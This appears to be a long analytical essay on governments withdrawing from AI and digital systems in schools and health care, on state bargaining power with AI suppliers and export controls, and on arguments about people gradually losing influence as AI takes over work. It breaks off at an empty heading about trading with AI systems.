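Some governments have given up a system permanently, because they no longer wanted it or because the supplier had gone, whereas staff in Dublin and London only had to manage until their computers came back. South Korea's withdrawal of AI textbooks in 2025 is probably the largest from any school system so far. It was quick, and almost no lessons depended on the software, but people are still arguing in court about who should pay.

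### South Korea's plan for AI textbooks

South Korea's education ministry announced in January 2023 that schools would get AI digital textbooks in 2025. The software would assess each pupil's level and pace, choose suitable material and show the teacher each pupil's progress. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* describes a launch in March 2025 for grades 3, 4, 7 and 10, in English, mathematics, computing and Korean for special education, with most other subjects to follow by 2028. But by the start of 2025 the ministry had held back Korean and home economics and delayed social studies and science until 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025).

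The state's auditors later examined how the ministry had reached its decision. The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* reports that officials made the decision in seven internal meetings. They ran no pilot and did not ask pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory. The ministry invited publishers to submit textbooks in August 2023 but supplied key technical standards only in December, so publishers had to redesign their systems. Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker quoted by Rest of World, told parliament that a printed textbook takes 33 months to develop, review and prepare, while the AI textbooks took 18.

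The auditors put spending on preparation between 2023 and 2025 at 1.41 trillion won, about $900 million, according to Herald Corp's *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*. School subscriptions would have added to this. In one forecast, their annual cost rose from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028, for a total of 2.8 trillion over the four years. Researchers at the National Assembly estimated 1.9 to 6.6 trillion. Most of the money therefore had not yet been spent when the government withdrew, which made withdrawing more attractive than it would have been a few years later.

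### Few pupils opened the textbooks

Opposition built up well before the launch. A parents' petition against the textbooks collected 56,505 signatures in May and June 2024, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*. The National Assembly voted late that year to remove the software's textbook status, but the acting president vetoed the bill. In January 2025 the ministry partly gave way and let each school decide for a year whether to use the textbooks.

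The ministry then said that over 30% of schools had adopted the textbooks, but that figure included schools that only planned to. Less than two weeks before term, only 17% had completed the approval process, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide*. In the city of Daegu, 98.3% of schools had adopted the textbooks or planned to, while in South Gyeongsang province just 0.3% had adopted them. Differences that large suggest that regional education offices influenced the choice more than individual schools did.

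In the first term, 37% of schools had adopted AI textbooks. The auditors found that, on average, 60% of pupils in those schools never logged in between March and May, and only 8.1% used the software on ten or more days. If the adopting schools were typical in size, about 15% of all pupils in the relevant grades and subjects opened an AI textbook in that period, and about 3% used one on ten or more days.

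Ko Ho-dam, a high school student on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical problems delayed lessons and that the material did not match Ko's level. Others complained of factual errors, extra work and risks to children's privacy. Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher near Seoul, liked the textbooks, which saved time and helped struggling pupils. Kim blamed the failure on haste.

In July 2025 the auditors surveyed 513 mathematics and English teachers at schools that had the software and found that 85.5% had never used it or had stopped. The most common reason was that it offered little more than a digital copy of the paper textbook. In a survey the publishers ran at about the same time, more than three quarters of teachers who actively used the software found it useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). The two results are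 compatible because most teachers who found the software useless would have stopped using it, and the publishers' figure covers only active users.

### What the August 2025 law changed

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had championed the AI textbooks, declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office the following April. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, had campaigned on a promise to rescind the policy. On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly passed an amendment that limits textbooks to printed books and e-books, and it took effect ten days later.

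Under South Korea's amendment, schools may still use AI textbooks as supplementary material, but they lost the funding that came with textbook status. A computing teacher interviewed for *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) said this made the software almost impossible to use in class. By the autumn term, 2,095 schools (19%) were still signed up.

Most classes had never stopped using paper, so returning to it took no time. Pupils who did not log in to their digital textbooks between March and May were presumably learning from other materials. The withdrawal therefore provides little evidence of how a school would manage after years of teaching through AI.

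The publishers had far more to lose, as they estimate that they invested 800 billion won, some of it in engineers and sales staff hired to work on AI textbooks. On 23 June 2026 more than ten of them sued the state for around 200 billion won. Hong (2026) reports in *AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch* that Chunjae Education and Mirae N, thought to have lost the most, were preparing their own suits. A separate constitutional complaint, filed in November 2025, could take two years or more.

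Administrative courts have so far sided with the ministry. In July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed a suit in which Chunjae's textbook company and YBM challenged the ministry's decision to make adoption voluntary (이데일리, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하*, 2026). In August another panel of judges dismissed a suit over subscription fees (박민경, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*, 2026). Both suits were dismissed without a ruling on the merits, so the decisions do not settle whether the state owes anyone damages.

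*AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박종진, 2026) reported in late November that several South Korean publishers had cut developers and that the government had no new policy to support them. Visang Education spent 37% less on research in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media 66% less, although both had higher sales and profits. According to an earlier article by 박종진, the government also left 3 billion won for a national AI education research centre out of its draft 2027 budget. The centre would have studied how AI affects education, which might have helped South Korea decide whether to return to the AI textbooks it had abandoned.

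The devices remain after the withdrawal. Education offices had given pupils 4.54 million tablets and laptops by October 2026, according to 이데일리's *학생 태블릿 454만대 풀고 유해사이트 접속 파악은 뒷전* (2026), though not necessarily for the AI textbooks. Pupils can presumably access an ordinary chatbot on many of them, as Estonian students did before their national app was introduced.

The next programme may be more expensive for a future government to leave. A publisher that lost money in 2025 will probably want a guaranteed payment before building anything for the ministry again. If the courts award damages, every supplier will also know how much compensation a reversal can bring.

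### Four other withdrawals

**Sweden** turned back towards printed books in 2023, six years after it adopted a national strategy for digital schools. The reversal concerned computers and tablets, not AI. A new government rejected its education agency's proposal for a further digital strategy. It did so partly on the advice of researchers at the Karolinska Institute, a medical university, who thought digital tools were harming learning. The government set aside 685 million kronor for schoolbooks in 2023 and 500 million for each of the next two years, roughly €150 million in all. Pupils now have a legal right to textbooks, and preschools no longer have to use digital tools with the youngest children. Older pupils still do much of their work on computers.

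The sharp fall in Sweden's mathematics scores by 2025 is weak evidence of whether its return to books worked, because the 15-year-olds tested that year had spent most of their schooling under the old policy. A government that changes its teaching methods has to wait about a decade for a cohort taught only with the new ones.

The **Los Angeles** school district launched an AI chatbot called Ed in March 2024 and switched it off about three months later. Ed told pupils and parents about grades, attendance and suitable exercises. The district had agreed to pay the start-up AllHere up to $6 million over five years, and had paid about half when the company ran out of money and furloughed most of its staff. Federal prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. The district kept the website that Ed had run on, and teachers and school offices continued to answer the same questions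 as before.

**Rwanda** lost a much larger service. Babylon began offering medical consultations by mobile phone there in 2016, under the name Babyl. Patients dialled a short code to speak to a nurse or doctor, who could text them a prescription. AI was added late and had a small role, helping nurses decide how urgent a case was. In 2020 the company signed a ten-year agreement with the government, and over two million people registered. Babylon collapsed in the summer of 2023, and the Rwandan service closed soon afterwards.

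Rwandans could go back to their local health centres, which had stayed open. This was a small inconvenience for people who lived next to one, but for those several hours' walk away it may have meant not seeing a clinician at all. Nobody appears to have published how many people this affected. Babylon also ran an NHS general practice in London with around 100,000 patients, which survived because another company bought it out of the insolvency. Closing it would have been much more disruptive per patient, because its patients had no other family doctor.

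**England's National Programme for IT**, which involved no AI, began in 2002 to give every NHS patient an electronic record. Deliveries ran years late and two of the four main suppliers left. The government announced in September 2011 that it would dismantle the programme. The National Audit Office put spending up to March 2012 at £7.3 billion and the benefits by then at about half that. Hospitals carried on with the local systems and paper notes that the programme was meant to replace, and later bought their own record systems.

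The programme was only partly dismantled. The last of the big regional contracts ran until 2016, and in 2013 the health department was still in dispute with Fujitsu, whose contract it had ended in 2008. The parts that worked stayed in use, including the national network and the systems that store X-rays as digital images.

| Programme | Age at withdrawal | Users reached | Old method still in place? | Who bore the loss | Time to return |
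|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI textbooks | One school term | About 15% of pupils in the relevant grades | Yes | Taxpayers and publishers; courts to decide the split | None for most classes |
| Sweden, digital-first schooling | 6 years | Nearly all pupils, to different degrees | Mostly | Taxpayers | 3 years of extra book-buying; still partial |
| Los Angeles, Ed chatbot | 3 months | About 100 schools at first, out of roughly 1,000 | Yes | School district and AllHere's investors | None |
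| Rwanda, Babyl | 7 years | Over 2 million registered, of about 14 million people | Yes, but far away for some | Babylon's investors and creditors; patients | None near a health centre; unknown elsewhere |
| England, National Programme for IT | 9 years | Digital X-rays everywhere; full records in a minority of hospitals | Yes for records, no for X-ray film | Taxpayers and suppliers | 5 years to end the contracts |

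### Why they could go back

Withdrawal was easy for the governments in the table mostly because the old method had carried on beside the new one in every case. The table therefore doesn't show that a government can always try AI and drop it if it disappoints. South Korea spent 1.41 trillion won on the attempt and withdrew within a term, but no Korean school had let its mathematics teachers go. Rwandan districts don't seem to have closed their health centres when people became able to phone a nurse.

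A programme's age had less effect than one might expect on how hard it was to leave. England's programme was nine years old, but most hospitals had never received the records system, so there was little to undo. A one-year-old programme could be harder to leave if a ministry had cut jobs on the day it started. The hypothetical radiology department would have been just as dependent if it had taken a month, rather than some years, to give up the staff who read its scans.

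Governments and school districts also have to want to withdraw. South Korea reversed course only after a change of president, and Sweden only after a change of government. In Los Angeles and Rwanda, the programmes ended because their suppliers went bankrupt. A minister who has promised that AI will transform schools has little reason to publish log-in figures, and may well keep paying for software that hardly anyone uses. Some programmes therefore continue even though they would be easy to stop.

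### The withdrawals nobody could make

The larger weakness of this evidence is that it covers only successful withdrawals, so it may understate how hard it is to withdraw.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments would like to leave 20 systems. For ten of them, going back takes a month. The other ten have replaced staff and training, and going back takes ten years. The governments leave all ten of the first group but can face the upheaval of leaving only one of the second. Going back then takes about 12 months on average for the 11 systems they leave, and only a month for ten of those. The average for all 20 systems would be about five years.

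This bias has less effect on cases in which the supplier failed. Los Angeles's ability to manage without AllHere did not cause the company's bankruptcy, so the collapse is evidence about a system that nobody had picked for being easy to leave. The June 2026 export-control order is similar, since officials did not choose the two models based on who relied on them. Collapses are still not a random sample, because start-ups with few committed customers are more likely to fail, and somebody may rescue a service that customers cannot do without, as happened with Babylon's London practice.

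In both forced exits in the table, people could do without the service or walk further for an alternative. These cases are mildly reassuring about chatbots and telephone consultations, but they aren't evidence about a school that relies on AI because it has no physics teacher, since none of these programmes had taken over work that nobody else was left to do.

### Danish schools and Google

In July 2022 Denmark's data protection authority banned schools in the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's Chromebook laptops and its Workspace software for documents and email. The schools relied on both every day. The municipality had not properly assessed the risks to pupils' data, which came to light after a father complained about his son's account. Pupils started the autumn term without their laptops. In September the authority suspended the ban so that the municipality could try to fix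 the problems.

Denmark's data protection authority banned Google's software in one municipality's schools in 2022. In January 2024 it ordered 53 of the country's 98 municipalities to stop passing pupils' data to Google for some of the company's own purposes, such as developing its products, and gave them until August to comply. They did so by getting Google to change how it handled the data, and their schools kept using the software.

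This was a case of supplier lock-in. Teachers in Helsingør still taught in August 2022, so by the restoration-time test their schools were not dependent on Google. But the schools had bought thousands of laptops designed around Google's software and stored years of work in it. The obvious alternative, Microsoft, is also American and would have raised similar questions about data. The authority had the legal power to make the schools stop using Google's products but settled for less, so a count of withdrawals would omit this case.

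Digital X-rays are even more embedded, and they came from the programme that England dismantled. Every acute hospital trust in England had them by the end of 2007. Hospitals then got rid of their film processors and film archives, and radiographers stopped learning to develop film. When the national contracts for these systems ended in 2013, hospitals bought new digital ones, sometimes from other suppliers. Changing supplier was a lot of work, but no one seems to have considered going back to film. Few people would want to, and the dependence is probably as harmless as dependence on electricity. Because nobody tries to go back, there are no failed attempts to record. If AI reading of scans ever becomes as embedded, a lack of governments struggling to abandon it will not be evidence that abandoning it is easy.

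## Bargaining between states and AI suppliers

A state that cannot easily leave a supplier can still bargain with it, and the result depends largely on what each side would lose if the talks failed. A ban covering one Danish municipality's schools had done Google almost no harm, but the company changed how it handled pupils' data after the regulator acted against 53 municipalities together.

### Who would lose more

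The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of imbalance in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports, which made up only 1.5% of Germany's imports. Either government could have stopped the trade, but Bulgaria would have suffered far more. Hirschman called the resulting power the influence effect. It grows with how much the weaker country gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to replace.

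In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argues that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. A ministry that depends on an AI supplier can therefore strengthen its position by wanting the service less or finding another source. It can also give the supplier a reason to want its business, or join with other customers so that the supplier cannot sell to them instead.

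Emerson also describes a response in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less, which leaves the imbalance unchanged. A ministry that had refused to let a supplier train its models on pupils' conversations might decide, when the contract comes up for renewal, that privacy matters less than it used to think. The concession would feel painless, but the supplier could make another demand the next year.

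Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Interdependence in World Politics*, a chapter of a book first published in 1977, distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much an outside change harms a country before its government adjusts its policies, and vulnerability is how much harm remains afterwards. They point out that the United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, but that this figure did not show how vulnerable the country was without an estimate of the money and time needed to switch to a substitute. The share of hospitals that use AI likewise does not show how vulnerable a country is without an estimate of the money and time needed to replace that AI.

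### Control over the hubs

A state can also have power over countries that deal mostly with others. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains that businesses seeking efficiency route their dealings through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice generally as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

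To cut other countries off from a hub, a government needs both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions through which it can give the order. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor and block bank messages, but that the United States could only monitor internet traffic because it had no institutions for cutting other states off. The export-control order of June 2026 showed that the United States has a way to cut other countries off from the most capable AI models.

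A hospital that sends its consultations to an American company may expose them to American legal demands. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits AI only partly. Banks use SWIFT because other banks do, so one bank can't easily leave alone, but a hospital can change its AI model whatever other hospitals use. Farrell and Newman also doubt that the theory applies to commodities that have many suppliers and need no network. Small AI models that run on a laptop are close to such commodities. The largest models need data centres that only a few companies can afford, and are much more like hubs.

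### What a fallback does to the price

A simple bargaining model can put a value on a fallback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI service is worth 100 a year to a health ministry and costs the supplier 20 to provide. If the talks fail, the ministry goes back to its old staff and procedures, which are worth 70 a year, and the supplier gets nothing. At a price of *p*, the deal makes the ministry 30 − *p* better off than its fallback, and the supplier earns *p* − 20. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties will settle where the product of their two gains is largest:

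(30 − p)(p − 20)

This product peaks halfway between 20 and 30, so the price is 25. In general:

price = (V − F + c − L) / 2

Here V is the value of the service to the state, F is the value of the state's fallback, c is the supplier's cost, and L is anything the supplier would lose, besides the sale itself, if bargaining broke down.

| Situation | F | L | Price | State's benefit with a deal | State's benefit without one |
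|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old fallback kept | 70 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 70 |
| Fallback has decayed | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Decayed, but a breakdown costs the supplier 20 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Decayed, but a breakdown costs the supplier 60 | 10 | 60 | 25 | 75 | 10 |

The price rises by 30 if the ministry lets its old staff and procedures decay, so keeping them in working order is worth up to 30 a year, even if the ministry never uses them. The supplier can charge more simply because the radiologists have left, although people usually associate hold-up with data formats and software fitted to one product.

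The ministry could also get the price down to 25 by making failed talks cost the supplier 60. But if the talks failed anyway, the ministry would have a service worth only 10, compared with 70 under the old fallback. If talks failed in one year out of ten, the old fallback would be worth 33 a year on average instead of 30.

The calculation assumes that both sides know all the numbers, that they are equally patient and skilled, and that this year's deal does not affect the next. It treats the ministry's spending on maintaining the fallback as a separate cost. It also assumes that the fallback would work as well as the ministry expects. If staff were so out of practice that the fallback was worth only 40, and the supplier knew this, the price would be 40. The model also includes only one supplier. If the ministry could switch at no cost to an equally good rival with the same costs, its alternative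 would be worth 80 and the price would fall to 20.

Economists have also questioned which fallback belongs in the formula. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) derives Nash's result from two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, they settle because the talks might collapse, so F is what the state would have after a collapse. In the other, they settle because they are impatient, so F is what the state has during the talks, which may be the same AI service under the old contract.

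Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, add that an outside option should not affect the deal unless the bargainer would really take it. This prediction did well in their experiment compared with the usual method. If neither side gains anything while the talks continue, the ministry and the supplier would split the total gain of 80 equally, at a price of 60, which leaves the ministry with 40. A fallback worth 10 would not change the price, because the ministry would not give up 40 to take it. With a fallback worth 70, the ministry would leave unless the supplier cut the price to 30.

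On this view, the old fallback is still worth 30 a year, but a fallback lowers the price of AI only to the extent that its value exceeds 40. A ministry that keeps a few retired radiologists on a list may therefore pay as much for AI as one that keeps none, although the list would be very useful in an interruption.

### Finding somewhere else to go

The most obvious remedy is to have several suppliers, which American departments tested when the government turned against Anthropic in 2026. The health department and the Pentagon could both replace Claude because other American companies sold similar models. A second American supplier gives a foreign ministry some protection against a price rise but little against the US government. Haefner (2026), in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, complains that too many executives choose models without asking who ultimately controls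 them.

A country can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Two Swiss federal universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre trained one, Apertus, on a public supercomputer in Lugano and released it in September 2025 for anyone to download. It is weaker than the best commercial models, and no dispute has yet forced a Swiss hospital or school to rely on it.

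The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud service. Customers have to give at most two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. In early 2024, soon after the Act became law, Amazon, Google and Microsoft began dropping their fees for customers who take their data elsewhere.

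These rights probably cover most AI services that schools and hospitals use over the internet. They would let schools and hospitals take their records and the AI's output, but not the supplier's model or trade secrets. The Act does not forbid penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. No ministry is known to have used the Act to leave an AI supplier during a dispute.

A state could also ask for a copy of the model itself. Companies that buy important software sometimes have a third party hold the code and release it if the seller goes bankrupt, an arrangement called escrow. Microsoft has a stronger arrangement with OpenAI, because its contract gives it rights to use OpenAI's models. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that Microsoft had everything it needed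 to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. Altman returned within days, so this claim was not tested.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and few ministries could get the terms it received. An ordinary escrow agreement covers the supplier's bankruptcy, so it would also need changing to cover a government order to cut off supply. The copy of the model should be held in the customer's own country, since a trustee in the supplier's country would have to obey the same order. The ministry would then need computers large enough to run the model and engineers who had already tried running it.

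### China's draft controls

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and China may restrict their export. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running models that contain restricted technology on computers abroad, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

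China's proposed export controls would ban exports of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others across AI, biomedicine and solar power, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds technology for generating malicious code to the proposed bans, and foreign schools and clinics have no use for any of these AI technologies.

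Restrictions on general models could affect schools and clinics more. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that the strongest models are a main target. If so, a foreign hospital could easily use the newest Chinese AI online, where Beijing or the company could cut off its access, but would find it harder to get a copy that nobody could take back.

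The draft had not stopped open releases by late October. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Another company, Z.ai, released its GLM-5.3 model for download at about the same time.

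By July, Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. That month, the Trivium China Podcast noted that Washington was moving to restrict Chinese open models too. Both governments could end up opposing an American ally's use of these models. Company takeovers could also reduce the supply. Sadki worries that deals such as the chipmaker AMD's agreement to buy the AI company World Labs will make it harder for developing countries to control their own models.

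A ministry can protect itself fairly cheaply by downloading a suitable model now and testing it. The copy will fall behind newer models, but a program that reads chest X-rays well enough in 2026 will read the same kinds of image just as well in 2029. The ministry could rely on the copy during an interruption in supply, though perhaps not for a decade.

### Giving the supplier something to lose

Joint purchasing is the most direct way for small states to matter to a supplier. The EU bought Covid vaccines this way. AstraZeneca was due to supply 300 million doses by the end of June 2021 but had delivered only 30 million by the end of March. The European Commission sued, a Brussels court ordered further deliveries, and the two sides settled that September. The size of the order helped the EU press its claim, but it could not make up for doses the factories had not produced. Joint buyers of AI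 would likewise be well placed to resist a price rise, but their size would help little if the supplier had run out of computing capacity or a foreign government had stopped the service.

Health and learning data are valuable to suppliers too. In January 2021 Israel agreed to give Pfizer national data on how its vaccine was working in return for fast deliveries. That April, Israeli newspapers reported that Pfizer had held up a shipment because the cabinet had not approved payment. By then Pfizer had months of Israeli results. A state that hands over its data in one batch has no leverage from it afterwards. It keeps more leverage if researchers have to work on the data inside the country, where it can end their access, although patients and parents may reasonably object to either arrangement. Estonia barred OpenAI from training on students' conversations to protect the students, and gave up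 most of this leverage by doing so.

Countries with land and electricity can offer sites for data centres. The best-known case is the United Arab Emirates, where Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project for OpenAI, was announced in May 2025. Because a data centre, like an oil well, can't be moved, these countries might gain bargaining power over time, as the host government does in Keohane and Nye's example of an oil company. The company may seem stronger while its agreement lets it set output and price, but the government gains the upper hand once it can rewrite the terms without serious harm to itself.

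However, the UAE needs American permission to import the chips, so the US government has power over the UAE as well as the company. No public dispute has tested whether the site would protect the UAE's access to AI. A host that shut down such a site might also cut off any of its own hospitals that used the computers there. Few small countries could supply as much electricity, since one gigawatt is more than half of Estonia's peak demand.

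The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar had both invested in Anthropic before June 2026, but their stakes did not preserve either country's access to Fable 5 when the US government gave its order. A minority shareholder cannot make a company ignore the law. France's public investment bank owns part of Mistral, a French AI company, and is in a stronger position because Mistral is subject to French law regardless of who owns it, although no dispute has tested that stake.

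### Estonia and OpenAI

The price of Estonia's contract with OpenAI is not public, but the budget of the whole AI Leap programme sets an upper limit. That budget was €4 million (about $4.6 million) in the pilot year and also covered teacher training and other suppliers. Even if OpenAI had received all of it, Estonia would have provided less than 0.04% of the company's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Bulgaria's share of Germany's imports in 1938 was some 40 times larger.

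If EU member states spent as much per head for their 450 million people through one contract, it would be worth about $1.5 billion a year, nearly 12% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A supplier would make some concessions to keep a contract of that size. But the members would first have to agree on what to buy, and the supplier would have to believe that they would all leave together, including those whose teachers liked the product.

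Estonia has more influence over OpenAI than its budget alone would give it, because OpenAI presents it as an early success while trying to sign up other governments. If OpenAI doubled Estonia's price, it would gain a few million euros but frighten customers worth far more. Estonia therefore has good reason to expect decent treatment in the next few years, particularly if contracts are public enough for other ministries to notice a price rise.

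A supplier's concern for its reputation protects customers less once it earns most of its money from existing ones. After Broadcom bought the software company VMware in 2023, it ended the sale of permanent licences, and many customers faced much higher bills. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the Netherlands' main roads and waterways, went to court, and in 2025 a judge ordered Broadcom to keep supporting the agency's software for up to two years so that the agency had time to move to an alternative.

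A domestic model can help the ministry bargain even if it is worse than the supplier's service. The risk assessment that TI-Hüpe published lists the possibility of a weaker model among the programme's dangers. In the bargaining example, the fallback is worth 30 less than the supplier's service, but having it lets the ministry pay less for the better service, which it uses every day. Pupils would be worse off only if the government made schools use the weaker model all the time, perhaps out of national pride or to justify its cost.

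A supplier's good intentions also cannot settle what its government will do. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but still obeyed it.

### Which of the two to aim for

A state can gain leverage over an AI supplier by making the supplier depend on it. The state's threats are credible when the supplier would quickly suffer a large loss that is hard to replace, and when the state could bear the consequences of carrying them out. An EU-wide purchase might meet these conditions in a dispute over price. A country that hosts a large data centre might also meet them, if its own hospitals did not rely on that data centre. Weaker parties also do better than their resources suggest when they care more about the outcome, as Keohane and Nye observe of North Vietnam's war with the United States. But a health minister would be willing to hold out only so long, because patients would bear most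 of the suffering.

If a foreign government orders the interruption, a state needs leverage over that government rather than over the supplier. The Netherlands has some because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding the machines from American chipmakers would be an extraordinary step, and it would hurt Europe, which buys the chips. A Dutch cabinet seems very unlikely to do this to restore an AI tutor or a program that reads medical scans.

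A good outside option is therefore a better aim than mutual dependence for nearly every small state, and for any service that patients cannot go without for long. It lowers the price if the ministry is really willing to use it, and it protects the service whether the interruption comes from a bankruptcy, a technical fault or an order from Washington or Beijing. Large states and blocs can reasonably seek both, but they should rely on mutual dependence mainly for better prices and terms, because even a supplier that wanted to keep the EU's business could not provide a hospital's night cover if its own government had switched off the model.

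## Could AI systems come to depend on people in return?

A state can bargain with an AI company because the company could lose money, but nobody has shown that an AI model loses anything when its owner switches it off. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. On that view, AI cannot depend on people.

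Even so, people might keep or lose influence over AI for reasons unrelated to any supplier's profits. Schools, hospitals and governments have always needed people to run them, but may need fewer as AI takes over the work. Future AI systems with their own goals might also need things only people can provide.

### Why governments have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that economies and states broadly give people what they want. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike, and partly because they cannot function without people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions and soldiers who will obey, so it has reason to keep them educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may matter more than elections,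 and that it is overlooked because nobody has seen a society without it.

If AI does the work, people lose both kinds of influence. They can still vote, but a government funded by taxes on AI profits loses less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. They add that AI may act on harmful incentives, such as a company's incentive to lobby against the public interest, more effectively than people do.

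The losses can also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing the law. If a government then pays everyone an income to make up for lost wages, it gains leverage over them. In the worst case, people can no longer influence what happens or even secure food and land. All of this can happen if firms and ministries follow their incentives, without any AI system planning it.

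The history of schools and health care gives the argument some support. The British army rejected so many recruits as unfit during the Boer War that the government investigated, and by 1907 Parliament had provided for school meals and medical inspections of pupils. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments in Europe and Latin America also expanded primary schooling after violent unrest in order to teach obedience. A state that ran on AI might still want schools to teach obedience long after it had stopped caring whether pupils learned physics.

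Pensioners do little paid work and are too old for military service, yet rich democracies spend far more per head on their health care than on younger adults'. Pensioners can vote for this spending, and younger people have reason to support it because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Both examples suggest that voters can keep their influence after a state's need for their work has declined. However, these states still need most adults to work, so the examples don't show what would happen if that need disappeared.

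### When teachers and doctors refuse to work

Within days of the army seizing power in Myanmar in February 2021, hospital doctors began a campaign of refusing to work. So many teachers joined that by May the authorities had suspended more than 125,000 of them, according to the country's teachers' federation. The army stayed in power, but it had to govern without many of the people who ran the schools and hospitals.

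Doctors can also use this power for their own benefit. In February 2024 South Korea's government announced that medical schools would admit 2,000 more students a year, an increase of about two thirds. Most trainee doctors walked out, hospitals postponed operations, and in April 2025 the government restored the old number for 2026. Critics accused the doctors of protecting their incomes at patients' expense.

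A government with good medical AI would have less reason to give way in either case. Radiologists would probably lose their leverage before nurses do, since software can read a scan but cannot turn a patient over in bed. Teachers have leverage partly because parents need someone to look after their children during the day. If an AI tutor teaches physics while an untrained adult keeps order, a minister can replace a striking teacher much more easily.

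Professionals could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well. A doctor who signs whatever the AI drafts could still go on strike, but would do little to check the hospital while working.

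Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills as soon as they think AI will replace them, which may be well before it can. Training as a radiologist takes so long that a school-leaver might reasonably choose another career because of a forecast. If enough school-leavers did, hospitals would need the AI whether or not the forecast was right.

### Would people let it happen?

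Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, as South Korean parents did over AI textbooks. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect it to weaken as companies use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

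Jedlička's objection seems stronger for visible changes, such as a chatbot in a classroom, than for less visible ones, such as a training post that nobody fills. Jedlička also says that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that even human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, ministries will keep needing officials, though perhaps far fewer. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing work to AI does not by itself disempower people, who can keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

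### A proposal to trade with AI systems

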